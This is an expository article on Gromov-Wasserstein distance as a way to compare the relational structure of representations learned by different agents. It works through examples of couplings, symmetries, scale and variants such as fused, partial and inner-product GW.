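# Comparing what different agents have learned with Gromov-Wasserstein distance

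## Why agents that learn the same thing can use different coordinates

Gromov-Wasserstein distance measures how much two collections of items differ in their internal arrangement. It uses only the distances between items within each collection, so it does not require a way to measure distances from one collection to the other. Mémoli (2011), in *Gromov–Wasserstein Distances and the Metric Approach to Object Matching*, developed it to compare objects such as proteins and three-dimensional computer models, where the same shape can appear in any position. Researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and psychology now use it to compare what different agents have learned. An agent here is any system that forms representations, such as a person, a brain, a neural network or a robot. The measure is useful for this because two agents can learn the same thing but encode it in numbers that bear no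 direct relation to each other.

### Representations and their coordinates

A neural network turns an input into an output in stages called layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation. When the network receives an input, such as a photo of a cat, the list of activations of all the units in one layer is the network's representation (or embedding) of that input at that layer. For a set of inputs, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines the representation as a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit. Each row is a point in a space with one axis per unit, and the activations are its coordinates.

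Suppose a layer has two units and processes four photos. The next layer computes a single output, the second activation minus the first, which is positive for animals and negative for vehicles. The table gives the original activations and three altered versions. In each altered version, the next layer's weights change to keep the output the same.

| Photo | Original | Units swapped | Rotated | First unit doubled | Output (all versions) |
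|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 5) | (5, 1) | (−3.4, 3.8) | (2, 5) | 4 |
| dog | (2, 5) | (5, 2) | (−2.8, 4.6) | (4, 5) | 3 |
| car | (5, 1) | (1, 5) | (2.2, 4.6) | (10, 1) | −4 |
| truck | (5, 2) | (2, 5) | (1.4, 5.2) | (10, 2) | −3 |

These networks produce the same outputs, but the cat in the swapped version has exactly the same coordinates as the car in the original. Comparing vectors directly across the two networks would therefore pair cats with cars.

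Swapping works in networks of any size. Write a two-layer network as $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the units. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the short argument: because $\sigma$ treats every unit alike, reordering before it is the same as reordering after it, and so

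$$W_2P^{\top}\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

A rotation mixes the units, so applying a function to each unit separately usually gives a different result before a rotation than after it. The ReLU function, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it could never output the −3.4 in the table. A layer without such a function can use rotated coordinates without changing what the network computes, as long as the next layer undoes the rotation. In other layers, one can still rotate the activations after the nonlinearity and let the next layer undo it. Klabunde and colleagues recount that some researchers have argued for ignoring every invertible linear change of coordinates, since a linear layer that follows can reverse any of them.

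Agents trained on the same task can end up with different coordinates because training usually starts from random weights, and a unit's number in the list doesn't affect how well the network performs. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) plots the hidden units of two networks that learned the same elliptical boundary, each with an accuracy of about 0.99. Each hidden unit corresponds to a line in the plane, and units with the same number in the two networks have lines that differ in position and orientation.

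### From coordinates to distances

Swapping and rotating both leave something alone, namely the distances between the points. In the first three versions of the example, the straight-line distances are these:

| | cat | dog | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 1 | 5.7 | 5 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4.2 |
| car | 5.7 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| truck | 5 | 4.2 | 1 | 0 |

Such a table is a dissimilarity matrix, which records how far apart an agent places each pair of items. The information it preserves, whatever the coordinates, is the agent's relational structure. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, explain its appeal for neuroscience. Comparing raw activity would require matching each neuron in one brain to a neuron in another, or to a unit in a model, and such matches are hard to establish. Comparing dissimilarity matrices doesn't require this matching. Their size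 depends on the number of items, so a layer of 50 units and a brain region of a million neurons yield tables of the same shape for the same items.

The question about two agents then becomes: do they keep the same pattern of nearness among items although their vectors differ?

Agents that perform equally well can still represent the same inputs at different distances from each other. In the last version of the example, the first unit's activations double and the next layer halves the weight it gives them. The output is the same, but cat and dog are now 2 apart while car and truck are still 1 apart. *Neural Teleportation* (Armenta, Judge and colleagues, 2020) applied rescalings like this to a trained image classifier and got very different internal activations with identical predictions.

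Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every set of weights that solves a task optimally in a two-layer linear network (one without $\sigma$). For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged but can badly distort the distances between hidden points. In a task about where items belong in a hierarchy, they picked an optimal solution whose hidden points form the outline of an elephant. They also reshaped the activations of a ReLU network that recognises handwritten digits, so that the activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the network's predicted class for any training image.

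Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* how nonlinear networks with one hidden layer can compute the same function but represent inputs very differently. Adding hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero or cancel one another moves the points that represent the inputs without changing the output. A wider layer can hold more of these units. For ReLU networks with enough units, and few test inputs relative to the number of input dimensions, they prove that a network computing any given function can have a pattern of similarities between inputs that correlates almost perfectly, either positively or negatively, with any chosen pattern.

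These are constructions, though, and ordinary training may never produce an elephant. Both papers also identify conditions that take the freedom away. In the linear case, Braun and colleagues show that if the network solves its task with the smallest possible weights, the inner products between hidden vectors have only one possible set of values. Distances follow from inner products,

$$\|h_i-h_j\|^2 = h_i\cdot h_i + h_j\cdot h_j - 2\,h_i\cdot h_j,$$

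so the relational structure is fixed too, and only a rotation or reflection remains free. Minimising the activations together with the outgoing weights also fixes a structure, although in general a different one. Networks that must tolerate random disturbances to their weights end up with this latter kind of solution, whereas tolerance to noisy inputs and good performance on new data impose no such limit. Theiss and colleagues find that small weights can single out one structure in nonlinear networks as well, under some further conditions. If separately trained agents do share a structure, then, pressure towards economical or robust solutions is a better candidate explanation than the task alone.

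Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten reached between 84.4% and 85.9% accuracy. They then computed a dissimilarity matrix for 1,000 images at every layer and measured how much of the variance in one copy's distances the other copies shared. The copies agreed closely in the first layer, but the shared variance fell to 44% in the last layer, and to 71% for a second network design. Most of the disagreement was about individual images, such as how far one dog lies from another, rather than about categories, such as how far dogs lie from trucks. When they averaged the images in each category and compared only the ten category centres, copies of the first design shared 88% of the variance in the last layer.

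### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who writes that two agents "represent the world in the same way" could mean any of the following.

- **Same coordinates:** each item has the same vector in both agents.
- **Same relational structure:** there is some way of pairing the items of one agent with those of the other that makes all the distances agree.
- **Same structure with the same item in each place:** the distances agree when one pairs every item with itself.

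The original and swapped networks above have different coordinates, but pairing cat with cat, dog with dog and so on makes every distance agree. Two objects can also share a structure but disagree about what goes where. *Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance for structured objects* (Vayer, Chapel and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example with four labelled points, where distance is the number of steps along links. In both objects, point 1 is linked to all the others. The first object also links points 2 and 3, which leaves point 4 linked only to point 1. The second links points 3 and 4 instead, which leaves point 2 linked only to point 1. A pairing can preserve every distance, but only if it matches point 4 in the first object with point 2 in the second, so the labels can't all agree.

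Suppose one agent places red at distance 1 from orange, orange at distance 4 from blue, and red at distance 5 from blue. A second agent has the positions of red and blue swapped. Both agents have the same three distances, so their relational structure is the same, but orange is close to red for the first agent and close to blue for the second. An experimenter who knows which colour is which can detect the swap by comparing the two distance tables entry by entry. A method that looks only for the best pairing will match each agent's red with the other's blue and find perfect agreement. That result is correct about structure, but it shows the swap only in the pairing.

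Philosophers have argued over a harder case since Locke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes a hypothetical person in whom ripe tomatoes produce the experience that grass produces in others, and the reverse. As PhilPapers' *The Inverted Spectrum* summarises the argument, it relies on colour sensations having an axis of symmetry, so that flipping them along that axis would preserve every relation between them. Then even the labelled tables are identical, and no comparison of distances could reveal the flip. The four photos above have such a symmetry, since exchanging cat with car and dog with truck leaves the table of distances unchanged. Whether human colour space has one is disputed. *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion* (Sundström, 2002) notes that doubters usually point to asymmetries between the colours as people perceive them. The less symmetric a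 structure is, the more its distances alone reveal about which item is in which position.

### Isometry, weights and metric measure spaces

The mathematical name for a pairing that preserves distances is an isometry. Given a set $X$ with distances $d_X$ and a set $Y$ with distances $d_Y$, an isometry is a map $\varphi$ from $X$ onto the whole of $Y$ such that

$$d_Y(\varphi(x),\varphi(x')) = d_X(x,x') \quad \text{for every pair } x, x' \text{ in } X.$$

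Rotations, reflections and shifts are all isometries of ordinary space. The definition does not use coordinates, so it also applies when $X$ lies in two dimensions and $Y$ in two thousand, or when one of them is given only as a table of distances.

Mémoli also gives each item a probability weight. The weights are positive and sum to 1, and they express how much each item matters or how often it turns up in the sample. If there are 1,000 test images and no reason to favour any of them, each gets a weight of 1/1000. An experimenter could instead weight situations by how often a robot meets them. Items, distances and weights together make a metric measure space, written $(X, d_X, \mu_X)$, where $\mu_X$ stands for the weights. Two such spaces are isomorphic, meaning they count as the same in the theory, if some isometry between them matches each item with one of equal weight. Mémoli's simplest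 example of spaces that are isometric but not isomorphic has two points at distance 1 in each space, with weights ½ and ½ in one and ¼ and ¾ in the other. Gromov-Wasserstein distance is zero exactly when two metric measure spaces are isomorphic, and otherwise it measures how far they are from being isomorphic.

### The choice of distance is part of the claim

So far, distance has meant Euclidean, or straight-line, distance. A common alternative is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If a dimmer copy of a photo halves every activation, its cosine distance from the original is zero, while its Euclidean distance may be large. Adding the same vector to every representation leaves Euclidean distances unchanged but can change cosine distances. Cosine distance also violates the triangle inequality, a requirement of the theory under which a detour can never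 be shorter than the direct route. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two 45-degree steps have cosine distances of about 0.29 each, which add up to less than the direct distance of 1. People still use cosine distances in dissimilarity matrices, but Mémoli's theorems about metric measure spaces do not automatically cover them.

The choice of distance can change results substantially. When Mehrer and colleagues switched from correlation distance (1 minus the correlation between two activation patterns) to Euclidean distance, the shared variance in the last layer of the same ten networks rose from 44% to 74%. Shared variance declined with depth under every distance they tried, so that finding is more robust than the specific percentages.

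Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, see no clear best choice among the usual options and propose another. Their distance adds up how much the network's output changes along a straight line from one representation to another. In the example with four photos, cat and dog would be 1 apart in all the versions, including the one where doubling a unit changed the Euclidean distances. However, this distance cannot distinguish two items if the output stays the same all along the line between them.

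Distances can also come from people's judgements, such as ratings of how alike two pictures look. This lets researchers compare a person with a network without recording neurons, but judgements and neural activity can differ even within one species. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a case in which human similarity judgements and activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, both separated animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies. The judgements also strongly separated human from nonhuman and natural from man-made, but the brain activity did not emphasise these distinctions.

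## Wasserstein and Gromov-Wasserstein distance, defined and worked through

Both distances come from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution of material onto another at the lowest total cost. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (Seyedi, Candelieri and colleagues, 2025) traces the field to Gaspard Monge, who asked in 1781 how to carry piles of earth to holes with the least effort. In Monge's version, each pile goes to a single hole. In 1942, Leonid Kantorovich allowed a plan to split a pile among several holes. Wasserstein and Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance are both minimum costs over such plans, but they differ in how the cost of a plan is calculated.

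### Couplings

Take one agent with $n$ items whose weights are $p_1,\dots,p_n$, and another with $m$ items whose weights are $q_1,\dots,q_m$. Each list of weights sums to 1. A coupling, or transport plan, is a table $\Gamma$ of non-negative numbers with $n$ rows and $m$ columns such that

$$\sum_{k}\Gamma_{ik}=p_i \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i}\Gamma_{ik}=q_k .$$

The entry $\Gamma_{ik}$ is the amount of weight that the coupling matches between item $i$ of the first agent and item $k$ of the second. The conditions on the row and column sums ensure that every item's whole weight goes somewhere. If the first agent has three equally weighted items and the second has two, one possible coupling is this:

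| | u (1/2) | v (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| a (1/3) | 1/3 | 0 |
| b (1/3) | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| c (1/3) | 0 | 1/3 |

Here b's weight splits equally between u and v. Some splitting is unavoidable, because no number of thirds adds up to a half.

When both agents have $n$ equally weighted items, every one-to-one matching is a coupling whose table has a single non-zero entry, $1/n$, in each row and column. The coupling $\Gamma_{ik}=p_iq_k$ instead spreads each item's weight over all of the other agent's items, so it gives no information about which items correspond.

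### Wasserstein distance

Suppose the first agent's items have vectors $x_i$ and the second agent's have vectors $y_k$, all in the same space. The squared Wasserstein distance is

$$W^2=\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,k}\|x_i-y_k\|^2\,\Gamma_{ik}.$$

The formula multiplies each amount of weight moved by the squared distance it travels, adds up these products, and takes the minimum of the sum over all couplings. This requires a distance from each item of one agent to each item of the other. If one agent's vectors have 50 coordinates and the other's have 2,000, then $\|x_i-y_k\|$ is undefined.

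One can use another cost instead, if a sensible one is available. *Partial Gromov Wasserstein Metric* (Bai, Diaz Martin and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a cost is usually hard to define in practice. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) gives the example of a policymaker in a pandemic who wants to know the network of contacts through which a disease spreads, but only has data from a social network. The two networks probably resemble each other, but it is hard to define the cost of moving a person in one to an account in the other.

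### Gromov-Wasserstein distance

GW distance needs only the two dissimilarity matrices, $D$ for the first agent and $D'$ for the second. Its square is

$$GW^2=\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j}\sum_{k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}.$$

We can interpret the sum by drawing two matched pairs at random, with the entries of $\Gamma$ as probabilities. The first draw matches $i$ with $k$, and the second matches $j$ with $l$. The bracket compares the distance between $i$ and $j$ in the first agent with the distance between $k$ and $l$ in the second. The sum is the average squared difference between these two distances. Its square root is a typical difference, in the same units as the distances.

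The product $\Gamma_{ik}\Gamma_{jl}$ makes GW a different kind of problem from Wasserstein. Matching $i$ to $k$ adds a fixed amount per unit of mass to the Wasserstein sum, but the amount it adds to the GW sum depends on how the coupling matches all the other items, since a match can only be good or bad relative to other matches. This also makes the minimum much harder to find, which is the subject of the next section.

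Definitions of GW distance differ by a factor of ½. Mémoli includes the factor, as do Bauer, Mémoli and colleagues (2025) in *The Z-Gromov-Wasserstein Distance*. Chen and colleagues leave it out, as does *Distance-Matrix Wasserstein Statistics for Scalable Gromov--Wasserstein Learning* (2026). All GW values from here on omit it. Halving a distance, or dividing a squared distance by 4, converts it to Mémoli's convention.

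The other convention is the exponent. One can replace the square with any power $p\ge 1$ and take the $p$-th root at the end. A larger $p$ gives more influence to the largest disagreements, and as $p$ goes to infinity, only the largest one counts.

### Agents A and B: one triangle in two positions

Agent A represents three items at

$$a=(0,0),\quad b=(3,0),\quad c=(0,4).$$

Agent B represents the same three items at

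$$a'=(10,0),\quad b'=(10,3),\quad c'=(6,0).$$

Rotating A's points a quarter-turn anticlockwise and then shifting them 10 to the right gives B's points. Every item has weight 1/3. Both agents place the first and second items 3 apart, the first and third 4 apart, and the second and third 5 apart, so their relational structure is identical.

The squared distances from A's points to B's points are these:

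| | a′ | b′ | c′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 109 | 36 |
| b | 49 | 58 | 9 |
| c | 116 | 101 | 52 |

The correct matching pairs a with a′, b with b′ and c with c′, and its Wasserstein cost is (100 + 58 + 52)/3 = 70. Pairing a with c′, b with a′ and c with b′ lowers the cost to (36 + 49 + 101)/3 = 62, even though every pair is wrong. No coupling has a lower cost, so the squared Wasserstein distance is 62.

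Much of the 62 comes from the shift, which we can remove by centring both agents, subtracting the mean of each agent's points. The means are (1, 4/3) and (26/3, 1), and the squared distance between them is 530/9, or about 58.9. Centring lowers the cost of every coupling by exactly this amount, so the squared Wasserstein distance falls to 62 − 530/9 = 28/9. But the rotation remains, and the ranking of the matchings can't change, so the best one is still wrong.

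The right matching pairs each distance in A with an equal distance in B, so its GW cost is 0. The Wasserstein matching pairs the distances as follows.

- The distance from a to b is 3, and it meets the distance from c′ to a′, which is 4. The squared difference is 1.
- The distance from a to c is 4, and it meets the distance from c′ to b′, which is 5. The squared difference is 1.
- The distance from b to c is 5, and it meets the distance from a′ to b′, which is 3. The squared difference is 4.

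These add up to 6. The sum in the formula counts each pair of items twice, once in each order, and gives each term a weight of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The cost is therefore 2 × 6/9 = 4/3. The same arithmetic for all six one-to-one matchings gives this table:

| a, b, c go to | Wasserstein cost | Wasserstein cost after centring | GW cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| a′, b′, c′ | 70 | 100/9 | **0** |
| a′, c′, b′ | 70 | 100/9 | 4/9 |
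| b′, a′, c′ | 70 | 100/9 | 4/9 |
| b′, c′, a′ | 78 | 172/9 | 4/3 |
| c′, a′, b′ | **62** | **28/9** | 4/3 |
| c′, b′, a′ | 70 | 100/9 | 16/9 |

The right matching has a Wasserstein cost of 70, the same as three wrong matchings. The coupling that spreads every item evenly over all three counterparts also has a cost of 70, so Wasserstein cost doesn't favor the right matching over a coupling with no information about which items correspond. The GW cost of the even spread is 8, far higher than that of any of the six matchings.

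Checking six matchings is enough, although there are infinitely many couplings. With equal weights, every coupling is a mixture of one-to-one matchings. The Wasserstein cost of a mixture is the average of its matchings' costs, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The GW cost of a mixture can differ from the average of its matchings' GW costs, but Peyré (2025) proves in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that it is never lower when the distances are Euclidean. So when two agents have the same number of equally weighted items and the distances are Euclidean, some one-to-one matching is always optimal. This guarantee does not extend to arbitrary dissimilarities.

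The Wasserstein result of 62 is the correct value for the least average squared displacement that carries A's points onto B's, but it doesn't measure whether the two agents have learned the same relations.

### Agent C: when all matchings tie

Agent C places its three items at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 4. All six matchings of A's items to these corners compare A's distances of 3, 4 and 5 with a distance of 4. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, so each matching has a cost of 2 × 2/9 = 4/9. The squared GW distance is 4/9, so the GW distance is 2/3.

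The value is well defined, but it does not determine a correspondence. A program will still return a coupling, usually one of the six, but which one depends on details such as where its search began. If C's items are the same three stimuli as A's, the program has a one in six chance of matching them all correctly.

The tie comes from C's symmetry. If an agent has an isometry onto itself that moves some items and preserves weights, rearranging its items by that isometry turns any coupling into another with the same objective value. An equilateral triangle has six such isometries, counting the one that moves nothing, and an isosceles triangle has two. An agent that places ten items at the same distance from one another has 10!, so more than 3.6 million matchings would tie.

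Symmetry in one of the two agents is enough to produce a tie, as the comparison of A with C shows. Ties can also occur when the agents agree perfectly. For the original and rotated networks of the previous section, the GW cost is 0 under both the right matching and the one that exchanges cat with car and dog with truck.

Exact symmetry is rare in measured data, but near-symmetry causes almost the same problem. If the sides of C are instead 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, the unique best matching pairs short sides with short and long with long, and its objective value is 0.36. The next two matchings have values of about 0.40. A measurement error of 0.1 in a couple of distances would be enough to change which matching is best. A coupling is therefore more trustworthy if the next-best alternatives are clearly worse, and we can't tell from a low GW distance whether they are.

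### What a distance of zero means

By Mémoli's theorem from the previous section, the GW distance is zero exactly when a weight-preserving isometry exists. The theorem assumes that $D$ and $D'$ are true metrics.

Suppose both sets of items are finite and all weights are positive. If such an isometry exists, the coupling that matches each item with its image makes every bracket in the sum zero. Conversely, suppose some coupling has cost zero. Then $D_{ij}=D'_{kl}$ whenever the coupling matches $i$ with $k$ and $j$ with $l$. If it matched a single item $i$ with two different items $k$ and $l$, taking $j=i$ would give $D'_{kl}=D_{ii}=0$, which is impossible because different items in a metric space are never at distance zero. So $i$ has only one partner. The same reasoning applies from the other side, so the coupling is a one-to-one matching. It preserves all distances, and since each item sends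 its whole weight to its partner, it also preserves weights.

*Shape Matching using Gromov-Hausdorff distances* includes the lemma that if two lists of points in Euclidean space of the same dimension have the same pairwise distances, some rigid motion carries the first list onto the second. For agents whose points lie in such a space, a zero GW distance therefore means that they differ by at most a rotation, a reflection and a shift. A left hand and a right hand have GW distance zero because reflections are allowed.

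The argument never used the triangle inequality, so the theorem still holds when $D$ isn't a metric, as long as different items are a positive distance apart. For example, it holds if all the distances are squared. *Sliced Gromov-Wasserstein* (2019) proves the theorem for squared Euclidean distances, and *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* (2020) proves it for any power of at least 1. But squaring changes the GW values a lot. With squared distances in the matrices, the squared GW between A and C is 260/9, or about 28.9, instead of 4/9. Two published GW values are therefore comparable only if they were computed from the same kind of dissimilarity.

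With cosine distance, the GW distance between two agents can be zero even when their items cannot be matched one-to-one. For example, cosine distance is zero between a photo and its dimmer copy, so an agent with both photos, at weight ½ each, has GW distance zero from an agent with a single photo. For general dissimilarities like this one, *A contribution to Optimal Transport on incomparable spaces* shows that a zero GW distance guarantees only a weaker kind of equivalence. With finitely many items, this means that the agents agree once we merge items that have identical dissimilarities to every item.

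Mémoli also proves that GW satisfies the triangle inequality. The proof chains a coupling from A to B with one from B to C to get a coupling from A to C, whose disagreement is at most the sum of the other two. The squared distance can violate the inequality, so anyone who wants to treat a collection of agents as points with distances between them should take the square root first.

### Equal lists of distances are not enough

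Since GW works on distances alone, one might hope to skip the search and just sort all the distances in each agent and compare the two lists. For triangles this would work, because three side lengths fix a triangle up to rotation, reflection and shift. With four items it can already fail. Take the points (0,0), (4,0) and (1,1), which both of the following agents share. The first agent puts its fourth item at (3,1), which makes a trapezium, and the second puts it at (1,−1), which makes a kite. Both have exactly the distances

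$$\sqrt2,\ \sqrt2,\ 2,\ \sqrt{10},\ \sqrt{10},\ 4.$$

However, the two sides of length $\sqrt2$ meet at a corner in the kite but not in the trapezium, so no matching of the corners preserves all the distances. With equal weights, checking all 24 matchings gives a squared GW distance of $3-\sqrt5$, or about 0.76.

The sorted list is still useful as a quick check, since agents with different lists can't be isometric. It is less clear how much can be inferred from equal lists. Mémoli notes in *The Gromov-Wasserstein distance and distributional invariants of datasets* that many applications have relied on this distribution of distances, but that how well it tells objects apart is not yet well understood.

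### Rotation drops out, but scale does not

Unlike a rotation or a shift, an enlargement of an agent's whole representation changes its distances, and so it changes GW. To see by how much, it helps to have one more result from Mémoli's theorem. Call the root-mean-square distance within an agent its spread,

$$s=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}D_{ij}^2\,p_i\,p_j}\,,$$

where the sum includes the zero distance from each item to itself. The GW distance from an agent to a single point equals the agent's spread. By the triangle inequality, the GW distance between two agents with spreads $s$ and $s'$ is then at least $|s-s'|$ and at most $s+s'$.

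A's spread is √(100/9) = 10/3. Doubling A's coordinates doubles its spread, so the doubled agent must be at least 10/3 away from A. Matching each item with its enlarged copy gives exactly this value, so the GW distance is 10/3. This is five times the distance of 2/3 between A and C. A is therefore much closer in GW distance to C, a triangle of a different shape but similar size, than to a perfect enlargement of itself.

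Whether this is desirable depends on the question. If two agents give distances in the same units, such as metres in a room or ratings on the same scale, a difference in scale is a real difference. But in neural networks, the overall size of the activations often reflects how scaling is split between layers, as with the doubled unit in the previous section. An analyst who doesn't care about scale can divide each dissimilarity matrix by its spread or its largest entry before comparing. The theorem then applies to the rescaled matrices, and a distance of zero means they have the same shape. This corrects only for uniform scaling, because stretching a single axis, as doubling one unit does, changes the shape.

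The lower bound $|s-s'|$ alone can be enough to distinguish two objects. Mémoli compares a circle with the surface of a ball, measuring distances along the curve or surface. The largest distance is π in both, so it doesn't distinguish them. Their spreads are about 1.81 and 1.71, so the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between them is at least 0.10.

### The known correspondence as an upper limit

In many experiments the researcher knows which stimulus each item is, and can calculate the GW cost of the correct matching directly, without searching over couplings. This cost is at least as large as the GW distance, which is the minimum over all couplings.

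In the earlier colour example, swapping red and blue exchanges the distances 1 and 4 and leaves the 5 unchanged. With equal weights, matching each colour with itself therefore gives 2 × (9 + 9 + 0)/9 = 4, while the squared GW distance is 0. Both numbers are needed to see that the two spaces have the same structure but place the colours differently within it. Representational similarity analysis and most other common measures on neural networks start from the known correspondence, so they are analogous to the 4 rather than the 0.

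### When Wasserstein is the right tool

Wasserstein distance is the better choice when both sets of points have coordinates in a shared frame and position in that frame matters. For example, a single trained network might process a batch of photos from each of two hospitals. The activations come from the same units, so unit 7 means the same thing in both batches. If the second hospital's activations lie in a different region of the space, the network may behave quite differently on those photos. Wasserstein distance would reflect this shift, but GW distance would be zero if the second batch formed the same shape in the new region.

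Peyré gives a minimal example of this. A distribution on a line has weight 2/3 at one point and 1/3 at a point one unit further along, and both points are then shifted by $n$ units. The Wasserstein distance between the original and shifted distributions is $n$, while the GW distance is always zero.

Either distance can suit a swarm of robots, depending on the task. *Data-Driven Density Steering via the Gromov-Wasserstein Optimal Transport Distance* (Nakashima, Ganguly and Kashima, 2025) considers a group that must form a single row but can do so anywhere and in any orientation. The method penalizes GW distance from the desired formation, so the controller can choose whichever orientation is easiest to reach. If the row had to block a particular doorway, this penalty would be useless, because a perfect row in the next room would also have a GW distance of zero.

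Even in a shared space, Wasserstein distance is not always preferable. Chen and colleagues mention matching two three-dimensional shapes, such as body scans. Both shapes lie in the same space, but the optimal Wasserstein transport plan can send neighbouring points on one surface to places far apart on the other. GW penalises this distortion directly, so it tends to keep neighbours together.

When both distances are defined, Peyré shows that $GW\le 2W$, so a small Wasserstein distance guarantees a small GW distance. This is because moving each point only a little can change the distances between points only a little. The reverse does not hold, since agents A and B have a GW distance of 0 but a Wasserstein distance of √62, or about 7.9.

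### Fused GW: relations together with features

Sometimes the items have properties that one can compare across agents, as well as relations within each agent. In a molecule, for instance, the atoms have types and the bonds connect them. Fused GW, from Vayer, Chapel and colleagues, combines the two kinds of information. Let $M_{ik}$ be the cost of a difference in features between item $i$ and item $k$. In its squared form, one minimises

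$$(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,k}M_{ik}\,\Gamma_{ik}\;+\;\alpha\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\right)^2\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

over couplings, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$ this is a Wasserstein problem on the features, and at $\alpha=1$ it is ordinary GW.

Features can break some of these ties. Suppose a is an animal in agent A and the other two items are vehicles, and that agent C also has one animal and two vehicles. Let $M_{ik}$ be 0 if the categories agree and 1 if they don't. All six matchings still have a relational cost of 4/9. The two that pair the animals with each other have no feature cost, while the other four each pair an animal with a vehicle twice, for a feature cost of 2/3. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the total costs are 2/9 and 5/9. The two matchings with the lower total differ only in how they pair the vehicles, and choosing between them would require further information.

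Category labels are part of the known correspondence, so when fused GW recovers the right matching, its success is partly due to the labels. The result also depends on $\alpha$, which the analyst has to choose.

Earlier work had established only a weakened triangle inequality for fused GW. Bauer and colleagues prove the full inequality for a version that takes an additional root inside the sum. They derive it from a general construction in which the relation between two items can be a value in any metric space, such as a vector or a probability distribution, not just a single number.

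### Partial and unbalanced GW: items without a counterpart

A coupling has to match all the weight on both sides, which is a problem if one agent has an item that the other lacks. If we add a fourth item to agent B at (10, 100), far from the rest, and give each of B's four items weight 1/4, B's spread rises from 3.3 to about 60.7. By the lower bound above, B's GW distance from A is then more than 57, although three of its four items fit A perfectly.

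Partial GW lets the coupling leave some weight unmatched. In the simplest version, the analyst fixes the total weight $\rho$ to match. The row and column sums may be smaller than the items' weights, as long as the whole table sums to $\rho$. With $\rho=3/4$ in the example, matching a with a′, b with b′, and c with c′, each with weight 1/4, gives a cost of 0. This leaves the stray item unmatched, along with a weight of 1/12 on each of A's items.

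Bai and colleagues use a penalty instead of a fixed amount. In their version, each combination of two matched pairs contributes

$$(D_{ij}-D'_{kl})^2-2\lambda,$$

so matching pays off where the squared disagreement is below $2\lambda$ and not where it is above. As $\lambda$ grows, leaving weight unmatched becomes ever more expensive, and the result approaches ordinary GW. They prove that the $p$-th root of the minimum is a true metric, even between agents whose weights have different totals.

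Unbalanced GW is the more general family. It lets the row and column sums deviate from the items' weights in either direction, but penalises the deviation, using one of several forms of penalty. Bai and colleagues note that it is a usable measure of discrepancy, but that its properties as a metric are unclear in general. Semi-relaxed GW, which Chen and colleagues discuss, fixes one agent's weights and finds the other's as part of the minimisation. It suits cases where we know which items the second agent could have but not how often each occurs.

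Leaving items out also makes it easier to find agreement that means little. Agents A and C have different structures, but their partial GW cost is zero with $\rho=2/3$. Matching a and c, which are 4 apart, with any two corners of C is enough to achieve this. A report of partial GW should therefore include how much weight the coupling left out, and ideally which items.

### Inner-product GW: keeping the origin

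The GW formula still makes sense if one replaces distances with other numbers that relate pairs of items. A common choice is the inner product, which gives

$$\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(x_i\cdot x_j-y_k\cdot y_l\right)^2\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}.$$

Rotations and reflections about the origin leave inner products unchanged, but shifts do not. This variant is therefore suitable when the comparison should respect the meaning of the zero vector, for example when zero means that every feature is absent. Distances can't capture this because they don't depend on where the origin is.

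Agent A's item a is at the origin, so its inner product with itself is 0. For B's three items, the corresponding values are 100, 109 and 36. No matching can make these agree, so the inner-product GW distance between A and B is greater than zero. If we centre both agents first, their tables of inner products become identical and the distance is zero. Centring can therefore change the inner-product distance, although it has no effect on ordinary GW. Centred kernel alignment, a widely used similarity measure for neural networks, also compares centred inner products, but with the matching known in advance.

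### Wasserstein distance minimised over rotations

Another way to deal with rotation is to keep the Wasserstein distance and search for the best alignment as well. Heile, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rigid Invariant Sliced Wasserstein via Independent Embeddings*, describe this as the Procrustes–Wasserstein distance. For centred points its square is

$$PW^2=\min_{R}\,\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,k}\|x_i-Ry_k\|^2\,\Gamma_{ik},$$

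where $R$ ranges over all rotations and reflections. For A and B the best $R$ turns B back by 90 degrees. The distance is then zero, and the matching is the right one.

The advantage of this variant over GW is an explicit map from one agent's space to the other's. One can apply $R$ to the vector of a new item in agent B and see where it would lie among A's items, whereas GW returns only a coupling of the items compared. The drawback is that both agents need vectors of the same dimension, if necessary after padding the shorter ones with zeros. A table of human similarity ratings contains no vectors, so it can be used directly in GW but not in this variant.

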